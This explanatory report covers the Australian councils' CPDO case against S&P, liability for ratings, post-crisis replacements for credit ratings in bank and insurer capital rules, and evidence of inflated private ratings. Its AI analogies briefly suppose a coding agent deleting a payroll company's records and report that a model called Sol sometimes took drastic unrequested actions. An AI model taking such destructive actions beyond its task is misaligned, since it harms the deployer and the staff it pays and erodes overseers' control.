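Volatility measures how sharply spreads move. S&P first used 35%, as it had for a similar product, but with that figure and the bank's other inputs the notes would not reach AAA. ABN Amro then told S&P in writing, five times, that the indices' actual average volatility had been 15%. S&P believed this and did not calculate the figure itself, although it easily could have. Its rating committee thought the bank's long-term spread was too optimistic and chose a lower one, but still used the false 15%. Jagot found that without this error S&P could not reasonably have rated the notes AAA. She could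 not establish where ABN Amro got the 15% figure.

A higher long-term spread improved the result because the model generated defaults separately from spreads. Spreads rise when investors expect more defaults, but in the model the notes collected the higher premiums without suffering the extra defaults. S&P's choice of 40 basis points for one year was also arbitrary. S&P knew that the notes would have missed AAA if the low period had lasted two years. Another input was a 7% benefit that the bank expected from replacing the contracts. Without it, the notes would have fallen below investment grade.

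By the time S&P rated the councils' series of notes, on 31 October 2006, it had decided that the volatility assumption should be 25%. But ABN Amro described the new series as a carbon copy of an earlier one, and S&P rated it AAA without modelling it. Modelling it with either 25% volatility or that day's actual spread would have ruled out that rating. A senior analyst who had worked on the CPDO ratings wrote that they "had nothing to do with the model". An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it applied an old model's test results to a new version it knew behaved differently.

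### What the councils lost

LGFS had long taken deposits from councils but was losing that business to firms selling CDOs. It asked ABN Amro for a highly rated product of its own to sell and bought A$45 million of the notes, then sold some to councils and kept about A$26 million. When the financial crisis began in 2007, spreads rose and stayed high, the conditions in which the notes were most likely to fail.

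S&P cut the rating from AAA to BBB+ in February 2008. BBB+ is still investment grade, but the notes were already worth less than 40% of their face value. LGFS's investment policy did not allow it to keep notes with that rating, so it sold them to its parent company at a loss of nearly A$16 million. The councils held theirs until the notes closed in October.

In the 2013 orders in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 6)*, Jagot awarded the councils between A$466,613 and A$2.8 million each, about A$15.9 million in total before interest. The smallest award equals a 93% loss on the minimum purchase of A$500,000. S&P had to bear a third of the councils' losses and half of LGFS's. Including a smaller related claim, S&P's share came to about A$14.3 million before interest and costs.

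### Why the councils were entitled to rely on the rating

The councils mainly sued S&P for *negligent misstatement* and for breaching Australian laws against misleading conduct. Negligent misstatement is a careless statement that loses money for someone who reasonably relies on it. To uphold this claim, a court must find that the speaker owed that person a *duty of care*, a legal responsibility to be careful. On appeal S&P accepted that its rating was flawed and argued mainly that it owed investors no such duty.

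S&P had never dealt with the councils. It argued that anyone in the world could read its ratings, so a duty to investors would expose it to unlimited claims. Clarke and Edwards (2014), in *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal*, explain why the judges disagreed. The duty covered only people who bought these notes, and the size of the issue and the minimum purchase limited them to 80 at most. S&P also knew how they would use the rating. The lack of a contract did not matter, because ABN Amro had paid S&P for the rating in order to show it to buyers.

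The judges gave great weight to the buyers' inability to check the rating. The rating was the only information available on whether the notes would pay, according to Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014), and no council could have repeated S&P's analysis. The councils also could not have asked for the missing information, because their staff "did not know what they did not know", as the appeal judges wrote in a passage reported in Banking Day's *Councils clear to collect on CPDO claims*. The court rejected the argument that the councils were partly to blame for their losses.

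S&P had to take reasonable care and have reasonable grounds for its opinion, but it did not have to be right. Its complaint that the ruling would "turn predictions about the future into guarantees" seems wrong, because the case against S&P rested on what it did in 2006. A careful agency could have rated some other notes AAA and owed nothing when they failed in the crisis.

S&P also pointed to disclaimers saying that investors should not use its ratings to make investment decisions. According to De Bruyne (2016), in *Liability of credit rating agencies*, the court answered that S&P's business depended on investors using ratings for that purpose. A disclaimer could make clear that S&P was not advising anyone to buy, since it did not know the buyers' circumstances. But it could not excuse S&P from taking care over the opinion itself, because a rating on those terms would be pointless. The court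 added that S&P should have displayed any such exclusion far more prominently.

Clarke and Edwards worry that the decision lets investors recover losses from risks they never tried to assess. They doubt that an English court would follow it, and suggest that a buyer who can't assess a product should pay for advice or buy something else. The councils had relied on a specialist, LGFS, but it hid its own interest in selling them the notes. The objection is stronger against LGFS, a financial firm that recovered its own losses on the same reasoning. CMS infers in *Financial lines* that a claim would be much harder if the buyer could assess the risk or afford advisers, or if the product were simpler.

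The European Union chose a stricter test. Since 2013, investors there have been able to sue a rating agency for breaking the EU's rules on ratings, but only if the agency did so intentionally or with gross negligence. They must also show that they reasonably relied on the rating.

### Ratings as opinion in the United States

US rating agencies have long argued that ratings are opinions, protected as free speech by the First Amendment. In 2007 a federal appeals court accepted much of this argument when the software company Compuware sued Moody's. The court called a rating a "predictive opinion" and found nothing in it that anyone could prove false. Carelessness was enough in Australia, but when the First Amendment fully protects a rating, an investor may have to show that the agency knew the rating was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true.

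This protection is weaker when an agency provides a rating to a small group of investors. De Bruyne describes a 2009 case in which Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank sued over such ratings. A federal court in New York let the case go ahead and held that a disclaimer calling the rating an opinion was not enough protection. In 2014 a California appeals court sided with CalPERS, the state's public pension fund, against Moody's. It treated the ratings as statements about the investments' present condition, and thought reliance could be justified because there was too little public information for investors to judge the investments themselves. Both rulings allowed a case to continue without deciding whether the agency had to pay. They suggest that some US courts, like the Australian ones, consider whom a rating was for and whether its users could check it.

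In 2010 Congress made the agencies liable as experts for ratings that issuers included, with the agencies' consent, in the official documents for a public offering. The agencies refused consent, so issuers could no longer sell new asset-backed securities to the public. The next year a congressional committee voted to remove the liability. De Bruyne (2015), in *How the Threat of Holding Credit Rating Agencies Liable*, still considers the threat of lawsuits the best way to make ratings accurate. He may be right, but AI developers could respond to similar liability by publishing less in their system cards.

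### What a deployer could claim from an AI developer

Suppose the payroll company's coding agent deletes the company's records after the developer said that the agent rarely does such things. If the company bought access directly from the developer, a court would look first at their contract, whereas S&P and the councils had none, so the judges had to decide what S&P owed the councils. Contracts for business software commonly provide the service "as is", cap the supplier's liability, and exclude promises made outside the contract. Under such terms, a statement in a system card would probably not be a *warranty*, a contractual promise that lets the customer claim damages if it proves false.

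A cap could make even a successful claim nearly worthless. If the company pays $60,000 a year and loses $2 million, a cap of one year's fees would limit its recovery to 3% of the loss. Some contracts also include an *indemnity*, a promise to cover certain losses. In software contracts, this often covers claims by outsiders, such as copyright owners, but not the cost of rebuilding the company's own records. The company should therefore check what each promise covers and how large the cap is.

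The payroll company buys its agent from GitHub, but Anthropic makes the safety claims. Unless the company has also accepted terms with Anthropic, Anthropic is in roughly the same position as S&P, an expert whose statements reach the buyer through another firm. In a country whose courts follow the Australian decision, the company might try a claim for negligent misstatement, though its case would be harder to make than the councils' was.

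S&P knew that at most 80 buyers would use its rating, all for the same purpose. A developer publishes a system card for anyone to read, and its customers might use the model to write advertisements or to run a hospital. The developer can't foresee who will rely on the card or how much they could lose. The payroll company would have a better argument if the developer had written to it about this particular use.

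The company would also have to show that its reliance was reasonable, which depends partly on what it could have checked. It could have tested whether the agent keeps to its task, but it could not have checked a finding from the developer's internal logs. A court might therefore be more willing to excuse reliance on the internal finding, even though the company had less evidence that it was true.

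Specific warnings would hurt a company's case more than a general disclaimer. S&P told investors not to rely on its ratings, but did not tell them that it had never checked the volatility figure. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that Sol sometimes took drastic actions nobody had asked for, and advised users to supervise it. A company that read that warning and then gave Sol unsupervised access to its payroll would struggle to show that it had relied on the card reasonably.

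Even a company that clears these obstacles has to prove that the developer was careless. A deleted database doesn't prove carelessness, because even a model with a low failure rate sometimes fails. The company would have a much stronger claim if the developer had published a result it knew came from a broken test, but most of the evidence for that would be in the developer's own files. The councils had S&P's internal messages as evidence, yet the appeal over notes they had started buying in 2006 was not decided until 2014, and the payroll company can't wait that long to pay its customers' staff.

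### The states' suits against OpenAI

US states can also sue over misleading safety claims. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. They allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage people to harm themselves or others. The states want penalties, damages and changes to the product. Some also want limits on developing self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that the AI is aligned with human values. Florida had already sued in June.

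OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls and break reminders, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It said that no system can be perfect and that it would work with states on industry-wide rules. The states would have to prove their allegations in court, but such cases can be expensive for a company. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety.

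The suits rely on state consumer protection laws, according to CP24's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying it's hurting kids* (2026). Under many such laws, a state can act against a misleading claim without proving that a particular person relied on it. A business suing for its own loss usually has to prove that it relied on the claim, and the contract it accepted may limit its case. Whether these laws protect businesses at all varies by state. The alleged harms also come from conversations with a chatbot, so even a complete win for the states would do little to settle what a developer owes a company whose agent deleted its data.

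Businesses may still benefit from action by states. The Texas settlement with Pieces concerned figures advertised to hospitals, which shows that an attorney general may act against a company over claims it made to organisations. A trial in any of the suits against OpenAI could also make internal safety documents public, as the Australian case did with S&P's messages, and deployers might learn more from those documents than from the verdict.

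## What replaced credit ratings in financial rules after 2010

Suing a rating agency may compensate investors for a careless rating, but it doesn't change the rules that make other investors act on ratings. The US Congress addressed those rules in July 2010 in section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis. Federal agencies had a year to find all their rules that required an assessment of creditworthiness or referred to credit ratings. They then had to replace the ratings with whatever "standard of credit-worthiness" each agency considered appropriate (Dodd-Frank Act, quoted in Mollengarden). Congress wanted these standards to be uniform where feasible.

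There was good evidence that the old rules had distorted the market. *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (Soroushian, 2016), a brief from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, examines the official recognition of DBRS, a smaller agency, in 2003. Bonds rose in value if DBRS rated them higher than its rivals did and the higher rating eased a regulatory requirement. DBRS's opinion of the bonds had not changed, so the gain probably came from the ratings' new legal force. In 2002, regulators had cut the capital that banks needed for highly rated commercial mortgage securities. The prices of those securities rose relative to similar corporate bonds, but the prices of lower-rated ones did not.

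Removing ratings left regulators without a convenient way to separate safe bonds from risky ones. David Wilson, chief examiner at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told a congressional hearing in 2011 that it was hard to write definitions detailed enough to sort assets into risk classes, as the Basel accord had done. The accord, the international standard for bank capital, used ratings to sort them, so Section 939A stopped US regulators from adopting parts of a standard they had helped to negotiate.

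Soroushian groups the replacements into definitions that firms apply themselves, formulas supplied by regulators, and classifications from third parties other than rating agencies.

### A definition that each bank applies

Under the OCC's old rule, a bond was investment grade if two recognised rating agencies put it in their top four categories, or if one did and no other had rated it. The OCC's *Alternatives to the Use of External Credit Ratings* (2012) replaced this test with a requirement, in force since January 2013, that the bank determine that the issuer's risk of default is low and that the bank expects full and timely repayment over the bond's life. A rating in the top four categories no longer satisfies the rule automatically. The bank may use ratings alongside its own analysis or ignore them.

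In guidance published the same day, the OCC (2012) said that the amount of analysis it expects depends on the security's credit quality, its complexity and the size of the investment. A more complex security needs more analysis even if its credit quality seems very high, whereas many AAA buyers did the opposite before the crisis.

The guidance suggests three checks for an ordinary corporate bond. The bank confirms that the bond's yield and its default risk are each in line with those of bonds of similar quality, and that the company's finances are strong enough for it to pay. The guidance adds seven more for a structured security, such as a mortgage tranche, including how the deal allocates losses, how carefully the lender made the loans, and what happens to the tranche if the loans deteriorate. The bank should also ask whether the lender still uses the standards that applied when it built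 up its repayment record. That question would have been particularly useful just before the crisis, when subprime lending standards were falling. The yield check would probably have helped less, since Adelino found that yields on AAA mortgage securities did not predict which would fail.

A bank can pay others to do much of this analysis, but its management has to make the decision and ensure that the analysts are independent, reliable and qualified. The payroll company could likewise hire a security firm to attack its coding agent, but it would still have to decide for itself whether the results justify write access.

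The main weakness of a definition is that the bank judges its own investments. A bank that wants a high-yielding bond has a reason to find the default risk low, much as an agency had a reason to please the issuer. Examiners can reject the finding, but they would need the skill and time to dispute it. The wording is also vague. The SEC asks money market funds to confirm "minimal credit risks", while the Labor Department proposed "no greater than moderate credit risk" for one of its rules. Two careful readers could put very different numbers on these phrases, as they could on OpenAI's statement that misbehaviour by Sol was "low".

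Definitions also make it hard to distinguish degrees of risk. The Basel II accord sorted corporate bonds into four classes and required banks to hold between $1.60 and $12 of capital per $100 of bonds, depending on the class. The US version of its successor, Basel III, has a single class, at $8. Because a bank must hold the same capital for a safer company's bond as for a riskier one, it may prefer the riskier bond if it pays more.

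US regulators proposed new capital rules in March 2026 that would partly address this. According to *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Simpson Thacher, the rules would adjust the requirements for loans to companies, particularly investment-grade ones. If the final rules let banks decide which borrowers are investment grade, a bank could lower its own capital requirement by judging borrowers generously. The Federal Reserve expects to finalise the rules in December, according to Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026).

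### A formula supplied by the regulator

For mortgage securities and other securitisations, bank regulators replaced ratings with the *simplified supervisory formula approach*, or SSFA. It gives each tranche a *risk weight*, which determines how much capital the bank needs. A weight of 100% means $8 of capital per $100 invested, and the maximum of 1,250% means the full $100.

The official text of the rule, eCFR's *Simplified supervisory formula approach (SSFA) and the gross-up approach*, lists five inputs. Suppose a bank buys a tranche with these values:

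- *A* = 0.15. The tranche starts to lose money once losses exceed 15% of the pool.
- *D* = 0.30. Losses of 30% wipe the tranche out.
- *K*ᴳ = 0.08. This is the average capital requirement for the loans if the bank held them directly, here $8 per $100.
- *W* = 0.05. Borrowers behind on 5% of the pool are at least 90 days late, bankrupt, in foreclosure or otherwise in serious trouble.
- *p* = 0.5. Regulators set this surcharge. It rises to 1.5 for a *resecuritisation*, a deal built from other securitisations, as many CDOs were.

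The first step adjusts the capital requirement for troubled loans by treating half their value as lost:

*K*ᴬ = (1 − *W*) × *K*ᴳ + 0.5 × *W* = 0.076 + 0.025 = 0.101

The bank needs a full dollar of capital for each dollar of a tranche that losses of up to 10.1% of the pool would consume. Above that level, the requirement falls exponentially. For a tranche that starts at or above *K*ᴬ, the average is

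*K* = *p* *K*ᴬ × [e^(−(*A* − *K*ᴬ)/(*p* *K*ᴬ)) − e^(−(*D* − *K*ᴬ)/(*p* *K*ᴬ))] / (*D* − *A*)

Here *p* *K*ᴬ is 0.0505, and the two exponential terms are about 0.379 and 0.019, so *K* is about 0.121. Multiplying by 1,250% gives a risk weight of about 151%, or $12.10 of capital per $100. This is more than the $8 for holding the loans directly, even though other investors absorb losses up to the first 15% of the pool. The tranche is thin, so this investor would lose everything if the pool lost 30%. The surcharge *p* also raises the total requirement across all the tranches to about one and a half times *K*ᴬ.

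A tranche covering the remaining 70% of the pool would get a risk weight below 2% from the formula alone, but the rule sets a minimum of 20%. At that minimum, a US bank needs $1.60 of capital per $100 held, the same as for a AAA mortgage security under the 2001 rule.

The share of troubled loans has a large effect on the example tranche if the other inputs stay the same:

| Share of pool in serious trouble (*W*) | Risk weight | Capital per $100 |
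|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | $4.52 |
| 1% | 71% | $5.71 |
| 5% | 151% | $12.10 |
| 10% | 294% | $23.50 |

The formula therefore responds to bad loans only after borrowers have stopped paying. New loans have no history of missed payments, so a pool of poorly documented subprime mortgages would start with *W* near zero. *K*ᴳ reflects the regulatory category of the loans, but no input measures how closely their defaults are linked or whether house prices are falling. Soroushian suggests adding indicators such as house prices and local unemployment. Without them, capital requirements would rise sharply in a downturn, when banks find it hardest to raise money.

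The formula may also be inaccurate because of how regulators chose its settings. *Calibration of SSFA* (2015), a consultancy paper on the international version, reports that the Basel authorities invented many tranches and looked for settings that gave results similar to another model's. The formula's accuracy would then depend on that model's accuracy.

Because the formula is public, a bank can design a deal around it. If none of the loans is in trouble and *K*ᴳ is 0.08, the most senior tranche reaches the 20% minimum once the tranches below it make up about 12% of the pool. Making those lower tranches larger wouldn't reduce the senior tranche's capital requirement further, so a bank that cared only about that requirement would stop there, even if it knew the loans were unusually risky. Banks had used the rating agencies' software in much the same way before the crisis.

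The rule makes some kinds of gaming harder. A bank has to use the same method for all its securitisations, so it can't pick the one that gives the lowest risk weight for each deal. The formula also gives resecuritisations much higher weights. With *p* at 1.5 and the other inputs unchanged, the example tranche's weight would be about 574%. If a bank lacks the data for the formula, the weight is 1,250%. That gives banks a strong reason to demand information from sellers, whereas a deployer that accepts an AI developer's unexplained score usually faces no comparable penalty.

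Banks can't choose a more lenient formula, but their industry can lobby over its settings. In 2023 regulators proposed doubling *p* to 1 for ordinary securitisations, which alone would have raised the example tranche's weight to about 401%. According to the law firm Chapman and Cutler, the March 2026 proposal keeps *p* at 0.5 and reduces the minimum weight from 20% to 15%, but raises it to 100% for resecuritisations. In *SFA responds to revised Basel III capital proposal with final comment letter*, the Structured Finance Association, an industry group, welcomes the unchanged *p* and the lower minimum.

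These settings can influence what banks buy as well as how much capital they hold. *Proposed bank capital rules could deepen private credit ties* (Volkova, 2026) reports experts' view that the lower minimums could encourage banks to finance or hold assets linked to private credit, which is lending by investment funds and other non-bank lenders. A mistake in the regulator's formula affects every bank that uses it, rather than just the deals rated with one agency's model.

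Smaller banks with little trading can use a simpler method called the *gross-up approach*, but it often requires much more capital. A bank that owned the whole example tranche would need capital for its own 15% of the pool and for the 70% that ranks above it. If the loans' average risk weight were 100%, the tranche's risk weight would be 567%, compared with 151% under the formula. The senior tranche's would be 100% instead of 20%. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank regulator, published a calculator to make the main formula easier for small banks, according to Dodd Frank Update. Those banks may soon need the calculator because the 2026 proposal would abolish the gross-up approach.

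### Classifications from other organisations

Regulators sometimes replaced a credit rating with another organisation's grade. US bank regulators chose the OECD's country risk classes to set how much capital banks must hold against lending to foreign governments and banks. Governments use these classes to set minimum charges for insuring exports sold on credit.

Using the OECD's country classes saved regulators from assessing each country themselves, but the classes measure something different. Soroushian quotes the OECD's warning that they "are not sovereign risk classifications" and should not be compared with agencies' ratings of governments. A country's class can be accurate for its intended purpose and still be a poor guide to whether the government will repay a bond. GitHub's FedRAMP authorisation is limited in the same way when used as evidence about a coding agent.

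A new assessor can also have conflicts of interest. State insurance regulators, whose rules mostly kept ratings, hired the asset managers PIMCO and later BlackRock to model insurers' mortgage securities. Because the regulators chose these firms, issuers could not shop for a better result. But an asset manager might use what it learns from such work in its own investing, and Soroushian recommends that regulators regularly check the barriers between the modeling and investing businesses. He also warns that the new rules could encourage services that resemble rating agencies but face less supervision.

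### Keeping the rating but requiring a second look

International standards were less drastic than Congress's approach. In its 2010 principles, the Financial Stability Board asked authorities to remove ratings from rules where suitable alternatives existed, and asked firms to make their own credit assessments even where ratings remained. It also tried to limit the sudden effects of downgrades, for example by asking firms not to write contracts in which a downgrade automatically triggered a large demand for collateral.

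Such triggers can force many parties to raise cash or sell at once. Before the crisis, the insurer AIG had sold $379 billion of credit default swaps to financial institutions that wanted to reduce their capital requirements, according to Soroushian. AIG's high rating made this protection valuable to banks under the capital rules. Mechanical reliance on that rating left the banks dependent on AIG just when the securities it had insured were also failing.

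In the European Union, the 2013 regulation that let investors sue rating agencies also requires financial firms to assess credit risk themselves and forbids them to rely "solely or mechanistically" on ratings. Supervisors judge whether a firm's process is adequate for the size and complexity of its business. Investors in securitisations have to do further checks, including on how the original lender granted the loans. The EU also aimed to delete references to ratings from its financial rules by 2020 if it could find alternatives, but its bank capital rules still use ratings.

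The Basel III standards, completed in 2017, combine an outside grade with the bank's own judgement. In countries that allow ratings, a company's rating sets the initial risk weight of a loan to it, and the bank must then investigate the company. If the bank finds more risk than the rating implies, it must move the company up at least one risk class, but it can't use its own assessment to move the company down. For example, a bank needs $4 of capital for every $100 it lends to a company rated A, but at least $6 if it considers the company riskier than the rating implies.

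This arrangement keeps the detail that US rules lost, and a bank cannot reduce its requirement by assessing a borrower too favorably. But it gives the bank a reason not to investigate closely, because what the bank finds can only increase the requirement. The arrangement therefore depends on supervisors checking the quality of the bank's analysis. The OCC's definition has a similar weakness, because a thorough investigation may prevent a bank from buying a bond it wants.

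For a firm with few analysts, the Basel approach is probably easier to follow than the American one, because the firm can start from the rating and concentrate on looking for reasons to be more cautious. The payroll company could likewise use a developer's test results to set the broadest permissions it would consider, then use its own trial only to narrow them.

### What changed for banks and investors

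The legal change was clear, but it is harder to tell how much more analysis banks did. The OCC wrote that it did not intend to change the substance of its standard, because it had always told banks in its guidance to supplement ratings with their own research. It expected most national banks to have suitable processes already. Yet the earlier guidance had evidently not prevented overreliance on ratings, since the OCC acknowledged in the same document that banks owned "a significant amount of securities that were purchased with heavy reliance on credit ratings".

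The OCC did make banks reassess the securities they already owned. Two banking industry commenters had asked for an exemption for these holdings. The OCC refused because some structured securities last up to 30 years, and a bank could otherwise have kept them for decades without a new assessment. Banks had until January 2013, less than seven months, to check that their existing investments met the new standard. However, a bank could have met this requirement with analysis that it bought and barely read.

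Small banks worried about the cost. The OCC counted 599 small national banks and 284 small savings associations, each with assets of no more than $175 million, and concluded that the rule would not significantly affect a substantial number of them. It based this forecast on the view that they should already have been managing credit risk properly, and had not measured what the extra work would cost them.

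The cost of analysing a bond also depends little on how much of it a bank buys. If an analyst needs a day to examine a mortgage tranche, that day costs as much for a $200,000 investment as for a $200 million one. Small banks can share the expense by buying analysis from the same supplier, but if many of them do, its errors spread as widely as a rating agency's. They can also avoid complicated securities, which is sensible if they can't assess them.

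Section 939A did not apply to private contracts. A pension board could still tell its manager to buy only investment-grade bonds, and a fund could still promise to sell anything the agencies downgraded. LGFS had to sell its Rembrandt notes under a policy of this kind. These limits are attractive because both sides can easily check whether the manager has followed them, whereas a promise to buy only bonds with "low" risk can lead to a dispute after any loss. Ratings can keep much of their influence even where no regulation mentions them.

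Congress also let issuers keep paying for their own ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act told the SEC to study other ways of paying for ratings and, if it recommended none, to create a board that would assign agencies to deals at random, so that issuers could not choose their own rater. Brookings' *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete* reports that the SEC held a roundtable and published a study but has taken no action since 2013.

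## US insurers and privately issued ratings

Section 939A applied only to federal agencies, and US insurers answer mainly to the states. State regulators coordinate their rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), and for most bonds they still use credit ratings to decide how much capital an insurer needs. Insurers have since bought hundreds of billions of dollars of bonds with ratings that the public cannot see. Several studies suggest that these ratings are too high, and a procedure for overruling them began operating in 2026.

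### How a rating sets an insurer's capital

A life insurer collects premiums for years before it pays most claims, and it invests much of the money in bonds. The NAIC gives each bond a grade, called a *designation*, which sets the bond's capital charge. The charge is the percentage of the bond's value that the insurer needs in capital, before an adjustment for how diversified its portfolio is.

The NAIC has analysts in its Securities Valuation Office who can grade bonds. But since 2004, insurers have not had to send them bonds that already have a current rating from a recognised rating agency. NAIC's *Rating Agencies* (2024) explains that the rating converts automatically into the equivalent designation. This *filing exemption* saves the office a great deal of work. To take part, an agency only has to register with the SEC and apply. Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026), who all work for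 the NAIC, acknowledge in *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* that this arrangement leaves regulators relying on the agencies "with no oversight".

A security breach in June 2026 interrupted the conversion. An intruder got into the NAIC's systems and took some of the agencies' data, and some agencies stopped sending their ratings. From 18 June the NAIC suspended all designations based on ratings. The agencies' data feeds were working again by 6 August, but the staff had a large backlog, according to the minutes of that month's meetings (NAIC, *Invested Assets (E) Task Force*, 2026).

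### Mortgage securities as the exception

In 2009 an NAIC working group recommended relying less on ratings, especially for new and structured investments. The NAIC then replaced ratings for residential and commercial mortgage securities with results from modellers it hired, PIMCO and later BlackRock.

Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022) studied the removal of insurers' capital requirements for mortgage securities, according to *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026). After the change, insurers were more likely to keep these securities when agencies downgraded them, and the effect was stronger among insurers with little capital to spare.

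A modelled grade can lower capital this much even if the model is accurate. Suppose an insurer paid $100 for a bond and has written it down to $70, which is what the model predicts it will return. The insurer expects no further loss, so a rule based only on expected losses would require almost no capital. But insurers hold capital to cover losses that are worse than expected, and the bond might return only $50.

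Keeping the downgraded securities was probably sensible in many cases, because selling in a panic would have locked in low prices. But the reform changed both who measured the risk and how much capital a given risk required. It could have introduced independent modelling with higher capital charges.

In 2023 the NAIC adopted a plan to model *collateralised loan obligations* (CLOs) as well, which resemble CDOs but consist of loans to companies. It then postponed the plan several times. The American Academy of Actuaries examined the NAIC's model and recommended keeping ratings but changing the charges. Some CLO tranches rated BBB-minus or lower would carry an extra charge if they make up 4% or less of the deal. NAIC committees approved these charges in June and July 2026, and in August the staff proposed returning CLOs to the filing exemption.

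### Ratings that few people can see

A *private letter rating* comes from a recognised agency but goes only to the issuer and a limited group of investors. It affects an insurer's capital requirement in the same way as a public rating. Insurers say they use private ratings to protect confidential information, which is plausible when the borrower is a private company. But confidentiality also prevents other analysts from criticising the rating. An assessor's report on an AI model would have the same weakness if only a few customers could read it.

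Life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew from $46 billion in 2018 (1.5% of their bond portfolios) to $481 billion in 2025 (about 12%). The Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) cites an SEC figure that small and mid-sized agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings insurers use. These agencies include Egan-Jones, Morningstar DBRS and KBRA. Specialised firms privately rated roughly 2,000 securities in 2019 and about 7,000 in 2023, while the three largest agencies privately rated about 1,000 in each of those years, according to International Monetary Fund figures reported in *Institutional Investor*.

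*Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, describes private ratings as ones that investors pay for. Earlier research found investor-paid ratings to be stricter than issuer-paid ones, but those investors mostly wanted help choosing bonds. An insurer also wants high ratings on its bonds because they reduce the capital it needs. A deployer could have a similar motive. If the payroll company's customers required an outside assessment before it could use a coding agent, the company might prefer a lenient assessor, even if it paid for the assessment itself.

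### The 2021 capital reform

At the end of 2021 the NAIC replaced six broad bond capital charges with twenty narrower ones. Under the old scale, a AAA bond carried the same charge as an A-minus bond, which encouraged insurers to buy the riskier one. The table shows how the reform changed the charges for four ratings.

| Rating | Charge before the reform | Charge after the reform |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.39% | 0.16% |
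| A-minus | 0.39% | 1.02% |
| BB-plus | 4.46% | 3.15% |
| BB-minus | 4.46% | 6.02% |

The new scale reflects risk better if the ratings are right, but it also makes small differences in ratings more valuable. Getting a BB-plus rating for a BB-minus bond used to save an insurer no capital, but now saves about $2.9 million on a $100 million holding.

Gschossmann and colleagues measured each insurer's exposure to the reform by calculating how much it would have raised the charges on the bonds the insurer already owned. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised the privately rated share of an insurer's bonds by 0.77 percentage points, from an average of about 1.6% before the reform. The shift was greatest among insurers with tight capital. More exposed insurers did not make a similar shift into privately sold bonds with public ratings, so they seem to have wanted the private rating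 itself.

The reform led exposed insurers to hold bonds with better ratings, but about half of that improvement disappeared when Gschossmann and colleagues corrected for inflated private ratings.

The reform probably explains only part of the growth in private ratings, much of which presumably came from the wider boom in private credit. Gschossmann and colleagues estimate that the reform created $33.3 billion of extra demand for privately sold, privately rated debt by the end of 2024, about 8% of the privately rated bonds that life insurers then held. Their method can't detect a response that all insurers shared, so the true effect may be larger.

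Drexler and Polacek also find that insurers facing higher charges turned to private ratings. In their data, large insurers had begun to respond by 2018, a year after the NAIC disclosed the new charges. The effect peaked in 2021 and was gone by 2025, whereas Gschossmann and colleagues find that it kept growing after the reform. Drexler and Polacek suggest that disclosure rules made it harder to inflate ratings. Since 2022, insurers have had to give the NAIC a report explaining each private rating, and since 2024, a bond without one is supposed to get a designation equivalent to CCC. This explanation is uncertain because the two studies disagree about whether the effect faded. Compliance was also poor. NAIC staff (2025) wrote that "a very large number" of private ratings had lacked the required report at the previous year-end.

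### Evidence that private ratings are too high

In 2024 NAIC analysts studied 109 securities that had moved from a grade by NAIC staff to a private rating during 2023. About 97% got a better grade, and the average improvement was 2.74 notches, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders*. The average improvement in 2020 was 2.375 notches. In the 2023 group, the average improvement was 3.01 notches at small agencies and 1.9 at large ones, and 17 securities moved from speculative to investment grade, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*.

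KBRA objects that the sample covered only 109 of the 8,152 privately rated securities that insurers held. A random sample of that size would be enough to detect an average difference of 2.74 notches. The main problem is that the sample may not be representative, because insurers may have moved these securities when an agency offered a better grade. That is a form of rating shopping, and it means the typical private rating may be inflated by less than 2.74 notches. The study also could not establish that the NAIC's staff were right, since it compared two opinions and did not track which bonds defaulted.

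The NAIC withdrew the study on 15 May 2025 for "further editorial work", saying that readers could misconstrue or misuse its information. It did not say that any number was wrong (NAIC, 2025). KBRA has attacked its rival Fitch for citing the study in December 2024, claiming that the NAIC had retracted it months earlier. The date on the NAIC's notice contradicts that claim. However, Fitch republished its report four days after the notice.

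*Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), by Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, compares privately and publicly rated bonds with the same grade. The privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to suffer an *impairment*, an accounting write-down that an insurer makes when it no longer expects to recover what it paid, but agencies downgraded them less often. The loss rates were below 1%, as The Royal Gazette notes, but the years covered were fairly good for borrowers.

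Drexler and Polacek studied defaults and prices, counting a bond as defaulted if it fell to the lowest designation, which covers ratings of CC and below. Among bonds that insurers bought as investment grade, 0.43% of privately rated ones defaulted each year, compared with 0.09% of publicly rated ones. After adjusting for other differences between the bonds, they found that private ratings added 0.5 percentage points to the default rate, equivalent to about one notch of rating inflation. For bonds rated around BBB-plus or better, the difference was 1.3 points, or about three notches. This measure may undercount defaults among privately rated bonds, because a private agency that is slow to downgrade bonds also keeps them out of the lowest designation.

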